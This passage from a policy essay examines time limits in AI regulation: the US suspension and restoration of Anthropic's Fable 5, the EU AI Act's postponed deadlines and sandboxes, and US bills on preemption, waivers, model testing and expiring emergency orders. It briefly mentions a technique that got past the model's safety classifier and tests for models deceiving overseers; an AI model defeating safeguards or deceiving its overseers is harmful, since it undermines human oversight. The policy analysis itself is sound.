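The Commerce Department imposed the restriction, judged the remedy and decided when to lift the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The law describes the controls as interim, but Lutnick's letter set no end date, so by default they would have continued until the department acted. Delay harmed Anthropic, which lost customers each day, much more than it harmed the department.

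### A voluntary testing period

A few weeks earlier, in late May, President Trump had postponed a much milder measure, an executive order on AI security, hours before he planned to announce it. Under the draft, companies could volunteer to let the government study new models for 90 days before their public release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Trump postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared that it would hurt American companies competing with China.

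Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences from the draft. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and officials designing the scheme would have to consult the commerce secretary. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than that. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework.

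The scheme favours the developer by default, since the company may go ahead when the government's 30 days are over, whatever the testers found. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his commerce secretary required a licence for Fable 5 under a different law.

Longer testing would not necessarily have prevented the suspension. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that before the launch it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and that they spent a total of thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Officials still suspended the model over a weakness that someone else had found. Testing before release can catch many problems, but a government also needs a procedure for those found later.

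### OpenAI's staggered release

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, while Fable 5 was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks, and released the model more widely by 9 July.

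*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's leverage over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements dating back to 2024. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Lutnick could have sent it a similar letter.

The staggered release did less damage than the suspension because customers had to wait for a new model but did not lose one they were already using. Trusted partners could also test the new model at a smaller scale. But the conditions of the release were no clearer. "Coming weeks" is a forecast, and OpenAI did not name a test the model had to pass before general release. The company complained that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

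### Forty sets of rules and how to restart

Perez looked for rules on stopping AI systems in forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. They include laws, technical standards and company policies. Perez compared them on four points: what people can technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

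Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of any kind, such as a regulator's power to order a halt or a developer's duty to build in a way to stop the system. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting those thirteen as one would raise the share to seven out of 28, or a quarter.

None of the forty specifies who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence. Perez concludes that current provisions "almost entirely neglect" this stage. Restarting was not one of the four points of comparison, so the conclusion rests on Perez's reading of the rules. Readers can check it against the binding provisions, which a supplement reproduces in full.

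Vietnam has the most complete national law of the group. After a serious incident, its authorities can order a developer to suspend, recall or reassess a system. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not provide for halting a model that people are already using. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting.

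Perez also studied actual incidents in a public database of harm caused by AI. Two language models from different companies independently coded about 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. The database contains reported cases, so the figure may not hold for AI failures in general. But if people rarely stop AI systems, legislators have had few occasions to think about restarting one.

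### What agreeing the conditions in advance would have changed

In most of the arrangements discussed so far, the parties know at the outset when or how a restriction can end, even if the wording is vague. Anthropic had to find out during the suspension. It complained afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a failed safeguard, and began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score each failure on four questions:

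- How much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does the method work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the method into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the failure in June would have scored low on at least the first question. A government that had already accepted such a scale might have asked for a repair and left the model running. It might also have scored the failure differently, but the two sides would then have argued about how to apply a known standard. Anthropic should not set the scale, because it would prefer lenient scoring.

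Advance agreement could also have made the suspension narrower. If Anthropic had known that it might have to exclude foreign users, it could have prepared a way to verify nationality, or a list of hospitals and power companies that would keep access. American customers could then have kept using the model despite the rule about foreigners, and organisations defending important systems with Mythos 5 could have avoided losing it for two weeks.

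Officials would have given up some freedom in return. If the only condition had been a repair that passed CAISI's tests, Lutnick could not have held out for promises about future models. Some of what Anthropic offered was useful, including earlier access for government testers and computing power for their research. But the government got it from one company under pressure, and that company's competitors had not publicly made a similar bargain. Anthropic wants a law that sets the same rules for every frontier developer.

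A fixed list could also have stopped officials from acting on an unforeseen danger, or obliged them to restore a model that met the listed conditions but was still unsafe. Safeguards can pass expert testing and fail soon afterwards, as in the experiment Finke describes. A rule that guaranteed Fable 5's return once the classifier blocked Amazon's technique would have left officials unable to respond if somebody had found a worse technique the next day.

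Perez proposes letting officials issue emergency orders quickly, but having each order expire after a short period unless they renew it based on new evidence. Each order would include the reasons for it, the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the developer has met them. Affected companies could seek prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would provide for review but sets no time limit or conditions for resuming service.

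With a 14-day limit, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. To keep Fable 5 offline for the last four days, he would have had to produce evidence that it was still dangerous. Fable 5 might not have returned sooner, since Anthropic needed time to train the classifier and would have had good reason to finish it anyway. The main difference is that the government would have had to justify extending the order, whereas in June Anthropic had to persuade the government to lift it.

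An order like this is less likely to lapse by accident than an act of Congress, because one official can renew it with a letter, so routine renewal is the bigger danger. If Lutnick could extend his order every two weeks on his own assessment, the deadline would add little more than paperwork, so someone outside the department would have to judge the new evidence.

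## The EU AI Act's staged deadlines and their postponement

The European Union's AI Act gave companies between six months and three years to comply, depending on the rule, whereas Lutnick's order gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes. The Act has no end date, but each group of duties has a start date, and those dates have proved easy to change. A law postponing the largest group of duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before companies would have had to comply.

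### Four start dates

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and treats some other uses of AI as high-risk. Its third annex lists high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. Other high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

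The EU AI Act's original timing clause, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set four start dates between February 2025 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of them.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | What had to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
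| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 | Guidelines on what the bans cover |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | A code of practice |
| Commission fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Staff and procedures at the Commission |
| Transparency about chatbots, deepfakes and other AI content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output | Guidance on marking and labelling |
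| High-risk uses listed in the third annex | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Standards, guidance and national authorities |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The same, plus enough qualified outside assessors |

Officials finished much of this work late. The European Commission published its guidelines on the prohibitions two days after the prohibitions began. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 but appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties started. Neither delay mattered much, partly because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year after their duties began.

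The duties for high-risk systems needed more preparation. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a technical standard would turn that into tests an engineer can run. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by the end of April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to apply the standards. The standards were late. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and several governments were late in appointing authorities to enforce the rules.

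### Why the dates moved

Companies and some governments had started asking for a delay well before then. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay in an open letter. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed one, explaining that its consultations throughout 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges".

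It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because the late standards gave the companies their best argument. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council blame the postponement on missing standards, guidance and national authorities, and say that keeping the old date would have greatly raised the cost of compliance. But the Omnibus also made changes that the delays don't explain. It took machinery out of most of the AI Act, leaving the Commission to write equivalent rules under the existing machinery law, and it weakened the duty on companies to train their staff about AI. Like renewals of Section 702, the Omnibus had to pass by a certain date, and other changes were passed with it.

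The EU nearly failed to postpone the high-risk duties before 2 August, when they would have begun automatically. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected to agree in late April but were still arguing about which regulated products the Act should cover. They reached a deal in May, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June.

This default gave opponents of the delay little leverage in practice, even though they only had to hold up the bill until August, because most members of both institutions also wanted to avoid enforcing the rules without standards.

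Supporters of the delay had a reasonable case. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what the law required and might have had to redo the work later. Small companies often can't pay lawyers to help with this, as large ones can. In countries with no working authority to enforce the rules, companies that ignored them would also have gained an advantage over those that followed them.

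Civil society groups objected that people would suffer for a failure they did not cause. If a biased program rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant has none of the protection the Act was originally due to provide by then, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. In November 2025, 127 organisations called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The EU's data protection authorities were milder in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, which expressed concern about the postponement and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties.

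The Act already contained a milder way of dealing with late preparation. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025 but faced no fines from the Commission until August 2026, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported. Legislators could likewise have started the high-risk duties on time and delayed the fines until the standards were ready. Companies would then have had to begin assessing risks and keeping records. This would not have worked for systems that need an outside assessor's approval before sale, because there were too few assessors, but companies assess most of the uses in the third annex themselves.

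### Tying the dates to the standards

The European Commission first suggested a more flexible start date in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The duties for the uses in the third annex would have begun six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards and guidance were available, and those for regulated products 12 months after. If the decision came late or never, the duties would have begun anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

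Parliament and the Council removed the milestone and adopted those backstops, the latest dates it would have allowed, so the final law can't start any earlier than the Commission's version and might start later.

If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the duties for job-screening software would have begun on 1 September 2027, three months earlier than they will now, and those for medical devices on 1 March 2028, five months earlier. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference for job-screening software, and one after 2 August 2027 would have made no difference for medical devices either. The milestone would therefore have brought the duties forward only if the standards bodies had finished reasonably soon, and their record gave little reason to expect that.

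Fixed dates have clear advantages. Companies know now when they must comply, whereas under the proposal they might have had only six months' notice. The Commission would also have been poorly placed to judge whether the milestone had been met, because part of the late work was its own, and companies would have pressed it to find the standards inadequate while campaigners pressed it to find them good enough. Companies also help to write the standards, so without the backstop dates they could have delayed the law by delaying the standards.

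Fixed dates disconnect the deadlines from the reason for the delay. If the standards are ready in March 2027, people will still wait until December for protection that companies already know how to provide. If the standards are not ready by December, the duties will begin in the conditions that legislators found unacceptable in 2026. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, the Commission should have its support measures in place "in due time", but the Act provides no remedy if it is late.

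Legislators could postpone the duties again. A company that spent 2025 preparing for August 2026 paid early for work that its competitors could put off, and some of that work may not fit the eventual standards. Companies that remember this may prepare less for December 2027, and if enough of them are unprepared, another delay will again look sensible. Suspending fines but keeping the start date would give companies less reason to wait.

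The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. If the Commission publishes either late, companies will have less time to use it, but the duties will still start on the same day.

### What stayed on schedule for the largest models

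The postponement mostly affects duties that depend on what people use AI for, and the deadlines for frontier models did not change. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) lists the transparency rules that took effect the same day, which cover chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes.

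The Omnibus strengthened supervision in some areas. It made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect the company's premises and demand access to the system, and if the company refuses, it can charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter by banning AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

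Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, by which time developers will have replaced many of them. The grace period for high-risk systems has no end date in most cases.

### Systems that were on the market first

The amended Article 111 exempts a high-risk system from the duties if it was sold or put into use before they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the system's "type and model", so a company that has lawfully sold one copy before the date can keep selling identical copies afterwards without further obligations or certification.

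A company that sells its first copy of a program for ranking job applicants to an employer in Lyon on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the deadline, can sell the same program to 500 more private employers over the next eight years without taking on the high-risk duties. The employers are exempt from their own duties too, because the exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes users. A competitor that launches a similar program on 10 January 2028 has to comply in full.

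In 2030 the first company adapts its program to predict which current employees are likely to resign. This gives the program a new purpose, so the exemption should end and the company has to meet every requirement, including the assessment it avoided in 2027. Correcting spelling mistakes in the menus would not end the exemption. Replacing the language model inside the program probably would, because the new model might rank applicants quite differently, but the Act has no numerical test for how large a difference ends the exemption.

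The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is a change that the company did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The definition is awkward to apply to a system that never had a conformity assessment, and authorities will have to work out what counts as unplanned in such cases.

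The exemption may matter less for software than it would for lifts, because companies revise software often and many programs will lose their exemption within a few years. But the exemption also gives companies a reason not to revise their programs. A company that redesigned the ranking program to make it fairer could lose an exemption it would have kept by leaving the program alone.

Postponing the duties made this exemption larger. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the original cut-off was 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, so the program first sold in November 2027 would not have qualified. The Omnibus ties the cut-off to the new start dates. The duties and the cut-off both moved by 16 months for the uses in the third annex, but for regulated products the duties moved by one year and the cut-off by two. Under the original Act, a medical device with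 a high-risk AI component, first sold in March 2027, would have had to comply from August 2027. Now it has to comply only if its maker redesigns it, although the ordinary rules on medical devices still apply.

The temporary delay to the duties could have some permanent effects. A person who applies for a job in 2033 may be assessed by a program that is exempt because standards were late in 2025. Legislators could have avoided this by moving the start date but keeping the original cut-off date, so that systems sold during the delay would have to comply when it ended. Companies would have objected to having to design products for standards that did not yet exist. A fixed grace period of two or three years would have addressed much of that objection.

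The Act does set such a limit for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age. If the company in the example also sells its program to a city government, that version must meet the 2030 deadline, while private employers may keep using theirs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* also gives the AI components of certain large EU databases, including the one that stores asylum seekers' fingerprints, until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in use before 2 August 2027. The prohibitions have no exemption for older systems.

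Established companies gain most from the open-ended exemption, because they already have products to sell. Newcomers can use it too if they launch in time, so it also gives companies a reason to rush products to market in the autumn of 2027.

### Sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes, the Act's most deliberately temporary arrangement, let a company develop and test a new AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. British financial regulators introduced the idea in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Some studies suggest that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment in start-ups.

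The company and the authority first agree on a plan with objectives, conditions and a timeframe. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaking the Act during the tests, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. This protection is narrower than the waivers some US bills would allow, since the authority helps the company comply with the law and can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk.

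The Act doesn't set a maximum stay in a sandbox. Participation should last for a period that suits the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. But a company that tests a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox has six months, which it can extend once by another six if it explains why. The Omnibus also allowed this kind of testing for AI in many regulated products. The firm limit probably matters more for these tests because they are less supervised.

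When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the Commission's new sandbox rules, quotes their preamble as stating that leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that a system complies. Authorities and assessors should take the report into account to speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent". By default, therefore, the company's privileges then expire and it has to meet the same requirements as everyone else.

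Outsiders may learn little from these reports. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57* shows that an authority can publish one only if the company explicitly agrees, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. A company whose system performed badly has a reason to refuse. The Commission's draft rules would at least have made annual reports on each sandbox public, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* (2025).

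Every member state was supposed to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. According to an August 2025 count cited by Marcelin, only Spain's was operating. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. Spain's sandbox took in only 12 high-risk systems, but the experience helped the Spanish authority publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the Act, including some of the guidance that companies elsewhere were still waiting for.

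*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups the difficulties into capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies. Some authorities will have more money and expertise than others, and Marcelin warns that companies might choose the least demanding sandbox. The Commission's common rules are meant to prevent this, but it adopted them only on 10 November 2026, three months after the sandboxes were originally due to open. By then, the Omnibus had moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox. The law firm CMS had described the proposed Omnibus as providing for one from 2028.

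Under the 2024 timetable, the sandboxes were due to open on the day the first high-risk duties began, which was too late for a company that wanted help preparing for them. The sandboxes will now open later, but at least four months before those duties begin.

However, the exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to skip the sandboxes. A company that tests its product under supervision in the autumn of 2027 and launches it in January 2028 has to meet every requirement. If it skips the sandbox and launches in November, it may never have to meet them. The sandbox does provide advice and some protection from fines, and many customers may prefer a certified product, but it still seems a mistake to reward a company that avoided supervision.

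### Reviews and powers that renew themselves

Article 112 of the Act also sets out a long schedule of reviews. Every year, the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. Larger evaluations begin in 2028. The Omnibus postponed the duties but not the evaluations, so the Commission will have less experience to evaluate.

| Due by | Subjects include | Experience of high-risk duties: third annex / products | Under the original dates |
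|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | New high-risk areas, transparency and supervision; the AI Office's powers (once) | 8 months / none | 24 months / 12 months |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency | 20 months / 12 months | 36 months / 24 months |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | 44 months / 36 months | 60 months / 48 months |

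The 2028 evaluation must consider the fines that member states have imposed and the resources of their authorities, but after eight months there may be hardly any fines. The exemption for older systems will reduce the evidence further, because many systems in use by then will not have to follow the rules. It would have made sense to postpone this review by a year or more as well, or to have it examine harm from systems that are still exempt.

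None of these reviews can change the law by itself. The Commission reports to Parliament and the Council and, where appropriate, proposes amendments, which must pass both. If they do nothing, the Act continues as it is. The biggest revision so far, the Omnibus, came two years before the first large evaluation is due, though it refers to the yearly review of prohibited practices when explaining the two new bans.

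The Commission can make some changes without a new law, such as adding high-risk uses to Annex III, within limits, or adjusting the compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Parliament and the Council gave it most of these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers renew automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a period ends. The Commission must report on its use of them nine months before each period ends, which leaves Parliament and the Council about six months to decide whether to object.

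The Commission gains less from this default than the United States did in Intelsat, because it has no say in the renewal and either Parliament or the Council can stop it alone. Either can also withdraw the powers at any time before the five years end, or block an individual change within three months of hearing about it. Changes that have already taken effect would stay in force.

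## US bills with expiry dates: blocking state AI laws, waiving rules and testing models

While the EU was postponing its AI rules, some members of the US Congress wanted to stop states from enforcing theirs. The United States has no general federal AI law, so much of its AI regulation comes from the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Members of Congress have since proposed suspending state rules, waiving federal ones and testing the most powerful models, each for a limited number of years.

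### From ten years to five to nothing

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, objected that the bill would replace those laws "with nothing" and might block lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by AI systems. The Senate's version tied this ban on enforcement to federal broadband money, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, expected it to have much the same effect.

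In late June Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the bar, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar. The vote makes the opposition look broader than it was, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

Shortening the ban on state AI laws from ten years to five reduced the companies' potential gain by less than half. By Gersen's arithmetic, if each year counts for 10% less than the one before, a five-year ban is worth 63% as much as a ten-year one, and a three-year ban is worth 42% as much.

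The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

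### A three-year bar, then one without an end date

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws would still have applied to AI companies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the draft as a compromise on the ban's scope and length.

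Unlike the 2025 bar, this one came with federal rules. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would have given the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, though the centre's standards would have been voluntary. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

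Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by independent, licensed organisations. The bill drops the three-year limit, and Section 9 would indefinitely bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among its targets.

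Dropping the end date makes some sense. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of any model, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets federal rules in the areas it closes to the states. But if those rules prove too weak, the states would have to persuade Congress to change them, while they could have waited for the three-year bar to expire.

### Whether Congress would use the time

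The best argument for a temporary bar is that it gives Congress time to write one national rule before companies spend heavily to comply with fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most. Some state laws, for example, require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

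A bar with an end date also reassures people who doubt that Congress will act, because the states get their powers back if it doesn't. But a bar like the one of 2025 doesn't require Congress to write a national rule. Companies that prefer no rules at all benefit from delay, and 41 senators can usually block a bill. The incentives change only as the end date approaches, when companies that fear the return of state laws start to want a national law. Congress could therefore do nothing for most of the period and then decide in a hurry.

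At that point, companies could also ask for an extension. Supporters of a bar on state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress considers that law better designed than the 2025 bar, partly because it covered one well-defined activity and had an end date. But Congress, which passed the law in 1998 for three years, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. This history gives little reason to expect a temporary bar on AI laws to end on time, though the extensions may have been good tax policy.

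Meanwhile, the industry would grow and people would come to depend on its products. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, who told a conference in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI." (Keith places the three-year bar in the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft.) At the rate Ball estimated, a given AI capability would become about a thousand times cheaper in three years. States that found a new danger in the first year could do little about its source until the fourth.

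Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft. They warned that companies would use the bar to challenge other state laws in court. This seems likely, because a rule on how people may use a model often affects how a company has to build it. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to recognise suicidal users regulates the use of chatbots, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply.

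Congress could reverse the incentive to delay by, for example, ending a three-year bar on state AI laws after 12 months if it had not passed a national law by then. Companies that wanted one set of rules would then need Congress to act quickly, while companies that wanted no rules would gain only a year.

### How a company would obtain a waiver

Senator Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in September 2025, two months after the Senate removed the bar on state AI laws. The bill would let a company ask for an exemption from specific federal regulations or guidance that got in the way of an AI product, but not from the statutes behind them.

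The company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would list the rules it wanted waived, explain why the benefits outweighed the risks, and describe how it would reduce those risks. The director would have 14 days to send the application to the agencies responsible for those rules. Each agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for another 30. If an agency missed the deadline, the director would presume that it had no objection.

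An agency that refused a waiver would have to give its reasons, and the company could appeal to the director, who could overrule the agency and approve it. The waiver would take effect only once the company had signed an agreement with the director and the head of the agency. The bill does not specify what happens if an overruled agency head declines to sign.

The director could also apply for a waiver without any company asking for one. If it were granted, companies could then apply to use it. Such a waiver could end up exempting much of an industry, which would make it hard to describe as an experiment.

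Cruz told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass". The bill would require companies to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) still joined a letter opposing the bill, which the center said would allow waivers of up to a decade.

### Ten years, two at a time

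A waiver would last two years, and the company could request up to four two-year renewals, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless the company had broken its agreement and could not put this right, or circumstances had changed so much that it needed to apply again. Evidence of serious harm might count as such a change, but the agency that wrote the rule would have no formal part in renewals after deciding on the original waiver. Throughout the waiver, the company would have to tell customers that its product was a "temporary demonstration".

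The director would have to set up the programme within a year of the bill becoming law, and the programme would end 12 years after it was set up. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the programme began a year later, it would end on 1 March 2040. A waiver that began on 1 September 2028 could last until 1 September 2038. Nothing in the bill prevents the company from then applying for a new waiver, which could run to the end of the programme, eleven and a half years after the first waiver began. A waiver that began in 2034 would last at most six years if waivers end when the programme does, which the bill leaves unclear.

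When a waiver ends, the company has to obey the ordinary rules, as it would after leaving an EU sandbox. But much of Cruz's bill is about changing those rules. Companies would report to the director near the start, middle and end of each waiver, and the director would report to Congress every year on the benefits, the harms and the number of consumers affected.

Each May, the director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal. The list would have to include every rule that had been waived or for which an agency had refused a waiver, and explain why each should change. This format would make it awkward to report that an experiment had shown a rule was working well. Congress could then vote on the changes under a faster procedure, with debate in the House limited to two hours. The bill doesn't limit the final debate in the Senate in this way, so opponents there might still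 be able to delay a vote.

A company could therefore use its waiver to build a large business and then point to its customers as evidence that the rule was unnecessary. If Congress agreed, the rule would be gone before the waiver expired. This could be a sensible way to remove obsolete rules, but the evaluation would be more convincing if the agencies, or somebody else with no interest in promoting AI, wrote it.

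### Seven years of federal testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* later the same month. The bill would temporarily require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme, which the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

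The programme would test models for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon and attempts to deceive the people in charge. A developer that took part and supplied what the department asked for could release its model whatever the results, because the bill gives the department no power to block a release over test findings. The bill's main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress.

The department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, then update it at least once a year. The plan would include options for licensing and nationalisation. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law "unless renewed by Congress".

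If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have to start the programme by 30 May 2027 and deliver its plan by 24 February 2028. The first plan would draw on about nine months of testing. Congress would get roughly six updates before the programme ended on 1 March 2034. Legislators would have new evidence well before the deadline, but they would not have to vote on it.

The programme might also start to miss powerful models before it ended. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, the estimate that MIRI's team cites, then after seven years about 4.6 × 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ at the start. Smaller developers could then build models as capable as those the bill was written for without having to take part. The department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving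 it.

The bill's expiry clause is also flawed. It ends the programme but does not mention the ban on releasing models without taking part in it. Read literally, the bill would prevent anyone from releasing a large new model after 2034, because nobody could comply. Courts would almost certainly reject this reading and treat the ban as expired too, but a company planning a release that year would still want Congress to settle the matter beforehand. If the bill had clearly kept the ban in force after the programme ended, Congress would have had a strong reason to pass the permanent framework on time.

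### Emergency orders that expire

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. By then, the secretary would need a written finding to replace it with a final order, which would last 90 days. The secretary could renew the final order for 90 days at a time, without limit, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

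This is close to what Perez proposes. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. The expiry dates would have made no difference to Claude Fable 5, which was under export controls for only 18 days. But Anthropic would have known from the first day what it had to do, and the secretary would probably have had to show a far greater danger than the one in Amazon's report.

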